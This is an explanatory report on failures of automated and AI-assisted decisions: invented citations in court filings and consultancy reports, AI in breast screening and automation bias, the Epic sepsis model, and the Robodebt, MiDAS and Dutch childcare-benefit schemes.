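Legal research companies use retrieval-augmented generation to try to prevent invented citations. The program searches a database of real decisions, and the model writes its answer from the passages found. This helps because the model has real citations to copy. But the search may return a case from the wrong state, or one that a higher court has since overturned, and the model may present the losing side's argument as the court's decision.

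Errors about real cases are harder to notice than invented cases because the cited case exists. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors from all kinds of AI tools. Invented cases made up 53%, misdescribed real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Someone who checks only that each case exists could miss nearly half of the errors.

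Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran the first systematic test of these tools. They wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them in advance, which stopped them from dropping questions after seeing the results. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools and the general-purpose model GPT-4, then reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement.

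Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, one of the Thomson Reuters tools, answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on about 33%. The remaining answers were incomplete.

The researchers designed the questions to expose weaknesses, so these are not everyday error rates. The definition also covers much more than invented cases. The products have changed since 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest, although UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites them.

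In Charlotin's database of court cases, 117 of the entries for American lawyers name the AI tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers. In April 2026 a lawyer admitted to a federal appeals court that they had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers". AFP reports that the specialised tools seem more reliable than ordinary chatbots. That is plausible, but the database counts can't show by how much.

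### A brief that AI reviewed three times

In June 2025 a lawyer for Affable Avenue, the defendant in a trademark case, asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla demanded an explanation. The lawyer's reply contained another false citation, and the judge concluded that AI had apparently written it too. He then filed another brief that cited one more invented case.

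According to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he found cases for the first brief through an internet search, put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits. She wrote that she "does not oppose the use of AI to assist in legal research and writing", but had to act when "counsel refuses to verify those submissions". In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

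A lawyer in Louisiana made a similar mistake. The chatbot Claude wrote his first draft, and a law clerk caught invented quotations in it. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

### Deloitte's refunded report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that penalises people on income support for missing their obligations. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department published the report in mid-2025. Accounting Times reported that Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited nonexistent works attributed to his colleagues.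 Fortune (2025) reported that it also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

According to letters that DEWR later released, the department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used it to summarise a court case and for "completing and formatting citations", and accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that Deloitte had apologised without mentioning AI, and demanded the final instalment back, A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. In a later apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

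Suppose AI saved Deloitte A$4,000 of staff time on the citations. By the break-even rule from the first section, even if the refund were the only cost of a failure, leaving the citations unchecked would save money only when fewer than about one in 24 reports failed this way.

Deloitte and the department maintain that the findings and recommendations still stand. A critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on an undisclosed and "non-expert methodology". The analysis of the code may well be sound, since the known errors were elsewhere. But one error looks like more than bad formatting, because the report used an article on automated welfare to support a design principle when, according to the journalist who questioned the department, the article argued against excessive conditions on payments. The department published a corrected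 report in October 2025 and had to replace it with another in February 2026, according to its page for the DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

Two other large firms withdrew reports in 2026. EY's report on loyalty programmes cited a McKinsey report that does not exist (The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*). KPMG's report on AI agents had been public since October 2025. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text, found that only five of the KPMG report's 45 citations correctly pointed to their source. UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations said the report's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*.

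EY said its report was not part of any client's project, so there was no fee to refund. Firms have less reason to check publications that no client pays for, even though other people may rely on them.

### Why nobody checked

Checking every citation in a brief can take most of a day. At five minutes each, the 60 cases in the Affable brief would have taken five hours, or $1,500 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. If one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented case, somebody catches half of those, and the penalty is the median $3,000, the expected penalty is only $75 per unchecked brief. Checking would pay for itself only if being caught cost the lawyer at least $60,000, counting lost clients and reputation. Spending one minute per case to confirm that it exists would lower that threshold to $12,000.

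Time pressure makes it more tempting to skip checking sources. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that he and two colleagues had broken professional rules but fined only the colleagues (Keckley, 2026, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

Correct answers also build trust. Even in the Affable brief, 46 of the 60 cases were real. Someone who looked up five at random would have found at least one invented case about three times in four. If a brief contains only one invented case among 58, someone who checked five would find it only 9% of the time, and several clean spot checks in a row would probably persuade most people to stop looking.

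That example comes from a firm of about 440 lawyers in Illinois, where lead counsel argued that only one of his brief's 58 cases was false. Opposing lawyers then found 14 places where the cited cases did not support the brief's claims. The partner who used ChatGPT had 11 years' experience and knew other partners would review her work. Lead counsel did not think checking the cases was part of his final review. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*.

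Each lawyer seems to have left the checking to somebody else, which explains the failure better than ignorance does. The partner had published on the dangers of unverified AI, and another court had already sanctioned her for at least 12 invalid citations. Traditionally, a junior would have read the cases while researching the brief, so senior lawyers could concentrate on the argument. When a partner gets a draft straight from a chatbot, nobody has read the cases, but later reviewers may assume somebody has.

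Some lawyers file documents without reading them. One brief in New York went to the court with a chatbot's remark still in it: "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) adds that the lawyer had let other people use his login to file papers he had not written or reviewed. AI didn't cause this negligence, but made it easier to spot.

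### What it costs everyone else

The client can lose far more than the lawyer pays, as Affable did. But Charlotin says some lawyers still win after filing invented citations because they were right on the merits, and the Louisiana judge granted part of the motion. A later section on professional liability covers whether a client can recover the loss from the lawyer.

Invented cases waste opponents' and courts' time. An opposing lawyer has to search for each one, and confirming that a case doesn't exist takes longer than finding one that does. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that judges complain the problem distracts from the dispute itself. Accurate AI text can burden courts too. The head of the Law Society of England and Wales said that a lawyer using judgement might write three pages where commercial AI produces 60 loosely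 connected ones, according to GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* (2026).

An invented source is most harmful when it gets into a court's ruling, because later courts rely on earlier decisions. In Mississippi, a federal judge's law clerk used AI to draft an order blocking the state's restrictions on teaching about diversity. The order cited an appeal decision that didn't exist, included invented parts of the legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. The judge called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 an appeals court cancelled a preliminary injunction in the lawsuit and sent the case to a different judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). An Oklahoma judge has also admitted that one of his orders cited two cases that don't exist.

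Lawyers can also find invented cases through an ordinary internet search, without using a chatbot. In November 2026 judges criticised an English prosecutor for citing an invented case, which the Guardian understood had come from an AI answer in an internet search (guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*). The prosecution service had already apologised that summer for two invented cases in extradition appeals.

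### Junior lawyers

These rulings show that somebody still has to read the cases, but that may not save many junior jobs. If a junior used to spend 25 hours researching and drafting a brief and now spends five thoroughly checking an AI draft, 80% of the work is gone. Some work may return as people without lawyers file more AI-drafted lawsuits, because the defendants need lawyers to answer them. Charlotin's database can't show which effect is larger because it records bad filings, not employment.

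People who check AI's work may also get worse at it. Lord Sales, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, has warned that AI could make lawyers less skilled. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) models professionals who stay able to catch AI errors only if they work through cases themselves. In the model, they learn from the AI's failures, so the more reliable the AI is, the larger the share of cases they must work through. They must work through 75% of cases if the AI fails 30% of the time, the rate assumed for software development, and 92% if it fails 10% of the time, the rate assumed for radiology.

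Those shares are probably too high for law, since a junior also learns from reading a sound brief and the cases behind it. Bauer's other point, that clients can't tell from a good document whether its author could have caught a bad one, seems stronger. A firm that pays juniors to research by hand so that it will have competent checkers in ten years may therefore struggle to charge more than a rival that doesn't.

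## Radiologists: where the second reader still matters

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that software would read medical images better than radiologists within five years. Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand (Jones 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*). José Luis del Cura, a former president of Spain's radiology society, says there are more radiologists than before and that demand for them has grown even faster (Xataka, *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*). Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026) gives a projection that their numbers will rise by at least 26% over the next three decades, or about 0.8% a year.

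The technologists who take the images are scarce too. Jones, who works on staff training at a large San Francisco health system, says the Bay Area has 2,920 technologists and is short about 600, with median pay of about $142,000. That shortage is weak evidence against Hinton's forecast because software that reads scans doesn't do a technologist's job.

Hinton was wrong that AI would make radiologists unnecessary, but he was closer to right about how well the software would read scans. In breast screening, AI can probably replace the second of two readers on most scans, but it is much less clear whether it can replace the first.

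### What the software does

By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, and about three quarters of them were for radiology, according to Assodigitale. These radiology systems can detect abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and point out findings a doctor might miss (Wu, 2026, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*). Some also draft a preliminary interpretation.

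A radiologist then has to decide what a finding means for the patient, given their symptoms and medical history. A small spot on the lung may need a biopsy in a heavy smoker and nothing in someone whose scan showed the same spot ten years ago.

Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, told Xataka that AI currently creates more work than it saves, because the findings it flags can lead to further tests. On a chest X-ray, for example, a nipple can look like a tumour. Del Cura said that AI tools often increase the demand for radiologists' reports. If software cut the time per scan by 20% and doctors ordered 25% more scans, radiologists would work the same hours as before. Both men have an interest in saying that their profession is safe, but their account fits the continued demand for radiologists.

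### One reader or two

The best evidence on replacing radiologists' work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), cite an estimate that the second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. At their assumed speed of 50 scans an hour, the second reader spends about 45 hours reading for each extra cancer found.

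The trial enrolled almost 106,000 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. After a technologist took the images, the hospital's image system randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported reading or to the usual two readers. Neither the women nor the technologists knew the assignments. The radiologists did, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

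In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score throughout. On scans that scored 8 or more, they could also see the software's marks on suspicious areas, but only after first reading the scan without the marks. They were instructed to recall women in the riskiest 1% for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

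*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the "interval" cancers, diagnosed after a clear result and either before the next screening or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
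|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the trial, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened, did 44% fewer readings and raised hardly any more false alarms. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) also reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and only just did. AI-supported screening is therefore probably not much worse on this measure, but the trial doesn't show that it is better.

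The AI group also had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the difference could be chance. Most of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding those early is useful. But a few might never have harmed anyone, and those women were treated needlessly. Hernström and colleagues found 23 more cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, but it is fairly reassuring that none of the increase was in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to become dangerous. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

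### Scans that perhaps nobody needs to read

At least one radiologist read every scan in the trial, so the trial tested replacing the second reader, not full automation. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI. At 50 readings an hour, the 48,444 readings saved would have taken one radiologist about 970 hours, or six months of work. Where radiologists are short of time, they would probably spend those hours on other patients.

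An obvious next step would be to let software clear the scans it considers safest. In Lång and colleagues' breakdown of the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 30,464 had low-risk scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found only six cancers among them. That is about one cancer for every 5,000 scans, or 100 hours of reading. At $200 an hour, each of those cancers cost about $20,000 to find.

Second readings seem worth paying for if the alternative is to save the money, since finding a cancer early can save a life. But if radiologists are scarce, second readings may take time away from other scans. By the older estimate, 100 hours of second readings would find about two extra cancers, so a programme without enough radiologists for both might do better to leave the scans with low scores to software and keep two readers for the rest.

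Six is a small number, however, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from two to 13. It also leaves out any cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed. Radiologists consider symptoms as well as images. Of the 440 women recalled after a single reading, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump, and a fully automated service would need some other way to act on these.

A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, compared different ways of reading the same scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found about 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, with a plausible range from 7% fewer to 4% more. For this one task, that result is close to what Hinton predicted.

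But software can improve on average without improving on the cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not caught, the shares were 45.0% and 44.5%.

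### When the AI is wrong

A radiologist who checks the AI's reading protects patients only if she notices its mistakes. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how well radiologists do this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors choose the next step in a patient's care. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

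| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and still got most of these mammograms wrong. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's answer even when there is evidence against it. Even a careful radiologist can show it. If a system has been right ten times in a row, it is reasonable to give its next answer some weight, and on a hard image that may be enough to change the decision.

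The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in a clinic. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, far more often than those of real products, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment also compared ratings made with right suggestions to ratings made with wrong ones, so we don't know how well these radiologists would have done unaided.

A team led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham has since filled that gap by testing a commercial AI tool. Ten readers looked at 60 mammograms without the AI and again with it six weeks later. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that, of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the AI and only 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked at these scans a little less closely when they had the AI.

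False alarms did less damage. On healthy scans that the AI wrongly marked, readers were right 39% of the time with its help and 21% without it. Readers can inspect the marked spot and reject the mark, but they have no specific place to check when the AI marks nothing. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that people find it harder to catch a missing alarm than a false one.

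The effect could be large. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives a hypothetical example in which AI finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%. Of 1,000 nodules, the AI alone would miss 50. If a radiologist finds 71% of those and never rejects a correct finding, the pair miss about 15. If seeing the AI's answer first lowers that 71% to 39%, they miss about 30. The pair still beat either one alone, but the check is much less useful than the 71% rate suggests. In the worked example in the first section, automation lost money unless the check caught at least 76% of errors, so neither rate would be enough.

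MASAI's good results are consistent with these experiments. Lång and colleagues designed the trial to take advantage of the bias. They expected radiologists who saw a high score to look harder, and those who saw a low score to recall fewer healthy women. When the scores are usually right, this helps most patients, but it harms the few women whose cancers get a low score. The average result can improve even if those women's chances get worse. The researchers also warn that radiologists may come to rely on the software too much.

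The simplest remedy is to have the radiologist record a judgement before she sees the AI's. MASAI did this only in part, because it hid the AI's marks at first but not its score. Another remedy is to warn doctors about AI's errors, but this may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model made doctors' reasoning less accurate, even though all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI. A second human reader isn't fully independent either. In MASAI, the second radiologist could see the first one's decision, and in another experiment, the same bad advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

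### Where experienced readers come from

Experience seems to help readers resist wrong AI output. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false AI warnings of an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely flagged scans as normal without AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast imaging. Misleading AI output nearly halved junior trainees' accuracy on cancerous cases but had no clear effect on trainees who had finished a breast imaging rotation.

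As with junior lawyers, replacing beginners' practice with AI may therefore leave hospitals short of people who can check its work later. Experienced doctors may lose skill too. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found a growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study compared only the three months before the change with the three months after, so a difference in the patients could explain the drop, and Bauer notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI was the cause.

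This is a reason to keep training radiologists even if software takes over much of the reading. Trainees could, for instance, read a share of scans unaided, then compare their answers with the software's. This takes time, but it lets the hospital keep measuring how well its staff would catch the software's mistakes.

### A sepsis alarm that didn't travel well

A radiologist reading a mammogram can check the software by looking at the same image, but hospital staff had no such way to check the Epic Sepsis Model. The model, made by the patient-records software company Epic, warned staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

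Hundreds of American hospitals used the sepsis model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers did evaluate it, on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply alerts on about 7,000 of the stays, with about seven false alerts for every correct one.

A common measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The Epic model scored 0.63 in that evaluation. Its scores across all outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

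Distribution shift between hospitals probably explains much of this range. The first version weighted each piece of information the same way at every hospital. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they already suspect an infection. A model built there would learn to treat having the test as a warning sign. At a hospital that gives the test to everyone on arrival, the same model would raise alarms about healthy patients. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that results also depend heavily on how researchers define a case, so some of the variation may not come from the hospitals.

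A doctor on the ward could hardly have discovered the problem, because she sees one patient at a time and a missed case leaves no alert to review. To find it, somebody has to compare thousands of predictions with what happened to the patients.

Epic released a second version in November 2022, which learns from each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays at four health systems and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92, so much better than the old figures that those shouldn't be used to judge the current model. But it still produced many alerts, most of them false, and its accuracy varied widely between institutions. Because local training gives each hospital a different model, a good result at one is also weaker evidence about another. The researchers advise each hospital to run its own test.

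### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate test raises mostly false alarms when the condition is rare, because healthy people so outnumber sick ones. If *p* is the share of people who have the condition,

*share of alarms that are real = (detection rate × p) ÷ (detection rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)).*

Take a test that detects 95% of sick people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones, and use it on 100,000 people.

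| How common the condition is | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

MASAI shows the same effect. Radiologists using AI correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, but fewer than one in three of the women they recalled had cancer.

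Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm they do compared with a miss. A false alarm in breast screening causes anxiety, extra appointments and sometimes an invasive test. A missed cancer is usually much worse, since interval cancers tend to have a poorer outlook than those found at screening. If a false alarm costs $500, counting the distress, and finding a cancer late costs $100,000, then screening is worthwhile, ignoring its other costs, as long as there are fewer than 200 false alarms for each cancer detected. In the table, a condition that affects one person in 1,000 produces about 53 false alarms for each case detected, which is well within that limit. At one in 10,000 there are more than 500, so the test does more harm than good.

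This calculation assumes that somebody investigates every alarm. A nurse who has answered seven false sepsis alerts may be slow to answer the eighth, so false alarms can also lead to missed cases.

Radiologists are valuable partly because they catch false alarms before patients are recalled. In the first part of MASAI, the software put 490 scans in its highest-risk group, and 136 of those women were diagnosed with cancer. Recalling all 490 would have sent 354 women without a cancer diagnosis for more tests. The radiologists recalled 189, including all 136 who were diagnosed, and spared the other 301 a false alarm, though a few of those 301 may have turned out to have cancer later.

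### Letting software decide alone

One argument for removing the doctor is that doctors can also change an AI's correct answer to a wrong one. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors had access to the language model GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now old, but a better model wouldn't help doctors much if they couldn't tell when to accept its advice. But the trial used only six cases, and someone had already written a clear description of each patient, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

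Ángel Morales, who coordinates the AI committee of Spain's radiology society, told Xataka that European law classes diagnostic AI as high-risk, requires effective supervision by a radiologist and doesn't let the software make clinical decisions alone.

Automation has gone further in eye screening, where one system detects retinal damage caused by diabetes without a specialist reading the images. Sánchez reports that in a trial of 900 people with diabetes, the system detected the damage in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't, which met the targets set in advance for the FDA.

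These rates are worse than 95%, but the task suits automation better than most. The system answers one narrow question about people already known to be at risk, so the condition isn't rare among them. If one in ten has it, screening 1,000 people would produce about 87 correct alarms, 84 false ones and 13 misses. An eye specialist can correct a false alarm at an extra appointment. Nobody rechecks the 13 people the system wrongly cleared, so they depend on being screened again before the damage becomes permanent.

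## Welfare caseworkers: wrong decisions sent to hundreds of thousands

Welfare caseworkers check what people earn, decide which benefits they can receive and sometimes demand money back. In the 2010s Australia and the US state of Michigan gave much of this work to software, and between them they wrongly pursued hundreds of thousands of people. The software followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning to reach its decisions, but both cases show what can happen when a flawed procedure replaces caseworkers at scale. If a caseworker misreads a payslip, one household is harmed, and software with the same flaw repeats that harm for every household with a similar payslip. Dutch officials did use a model that learned from data, and partly with its help they accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

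### How Robodebt invented debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, because their benefit for each fortnight depends on their income in it. The government has long compared these reports with the figures employers send to the tax office. Before 2015, a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for exact pay figures, according to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

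Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, cut out most of this work. Software divided the earnings an employer had reported for a year, or for another period, equally among the fortnights in that period. If these averages didn't match what the person had reported, the person received a letter requesting an explanation. If they gave no acceptable explanation, the system treated the averages as real earnings and raised a debt, to which it could add a 10% penalty.

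Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then stops work to study and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She truthfully reports that she now earns nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$300 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight on the benefit | In reality | After averaging |
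|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$350 |

Over 13 fortnights this creates a debt of A$4,550, or A$5,005 with the penalty, for someone who owes nothing. Deanna Amato, whose court case ended the practice, was in a similar position, having worked full-time for six months before she claimed a student payment.

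Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, and few people on these benefits had them. Peter Whiteford analysed the government's data for the Royal Commission. In an article republished by Austaxpolicy, he writes that among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments. Unlike the robotaxis and Go programs in earlier sections, Robodebt failed on ordinary cases, yet it ran for four years.

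The scheme relied on recipients to correct its errors. It asked them about earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. The department still went ahead in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year.

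### What Robodebt cost

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It promised to refund all the money it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million to settle a class action.

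The victims' lawyers later appealed against that settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The court approved this on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

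According to Information Age, the lawyers estimate that victims have won or been refunded more than A$2.4 billion. That total seems to include unpaid debts that were cancelled. Refunds and compensation come to about A$1.34 billion, plus up to A$73.5 million for the costs of the second settlement.

The two settlements alone cost A$587 million, or about A$1,360 for each person with an unlawful debt. If an officer costs A$60 an hour, that would have paid for three working days on every file. Robodebt also didn't save the promised staff time, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to answer enquiries.

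Refunds can't make up for all the harm. One mother told the court that her son killed himself after the government demanded payment of a debt she says he did not owe.

No one knows how many of the 433,000 had been overpaid. The government argued in court that some had been, even though averaging couldn't prove it. Many people whose debts were based on payslips or bank statements received nothing from the first settlement, because the court thought those debts were probably valid.

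The scheme lasted so long mainly because officials were unwilling to admit a mistake. A more accurate algorithm would have produced fewer false debts, but it would not have changed that. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left averaging out and falsely claimed that how officials assessed income would not change. The judge who approved the 2021 settlement saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that, between a blunder and a conspiracy, "one should usually choose a stuff up". Two years later, after hearing 115 witnesses, the Royal Commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

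### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaire

During the recession that began in 2008, Michigan's unemployment agency failed to catch overpayments and fraud that the state auditor put at $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). In October 2013, the agency began using MiDAS, a $52 million system, to find such cases.

MiDAS looked for discrepancies in claimants' records and sent questionnaires to the people it flagged. It then applied a decision tree, sent notices of fraud and began collecting money, in many cases without any human involvement. It treated people as guilty of fraud if they didn't return the questionnaire or if they gave certain multiple-choice answers, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan had described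 MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020).

MiDAS also made Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale by spreading a quarter's earnings equally over its weeks. A person who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would seem to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those spent on unemployment benefit. The penalties were much harsher than Australia's. People found guilty of fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of 400%, so $2,000 of benefits became a debt of $10,000.

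In the full review of MiDAS cases, the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that involved an investigator, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. News reports often give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an early review of more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, according to The Washington Times (2017).

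Both figures measure the share of accusations that were wrong, not the error rate across all claims. That share can be very high when fraud is rare, as with medical alarms for rare diseases. If 1% of claimants commit fraud, and a system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, 85% of its accusations will be wrong. A fraud flag can therefore justify investigating someone without justifying taking their wages.

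The 44% figure shows that involving staff was not enough. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72% of the reversals in these cases to averaged quarterly wages (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The investigators weren't an independent check on the software. They may have trusted it too much, as radiologists sometimes do, or they may have been working from the same misleading figures.

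The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015, and by late 2016 state law required an employee to verify each one, according to FOX 17 (2016). It refunded $20.8 million. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people the state had wrongly accused. That is about $6,700 each before legal fees. Some of the accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, and Carr writes that some were still failing credit checks.

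### The Dutch model and the Dutch law

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of being wrong, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection regulator later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

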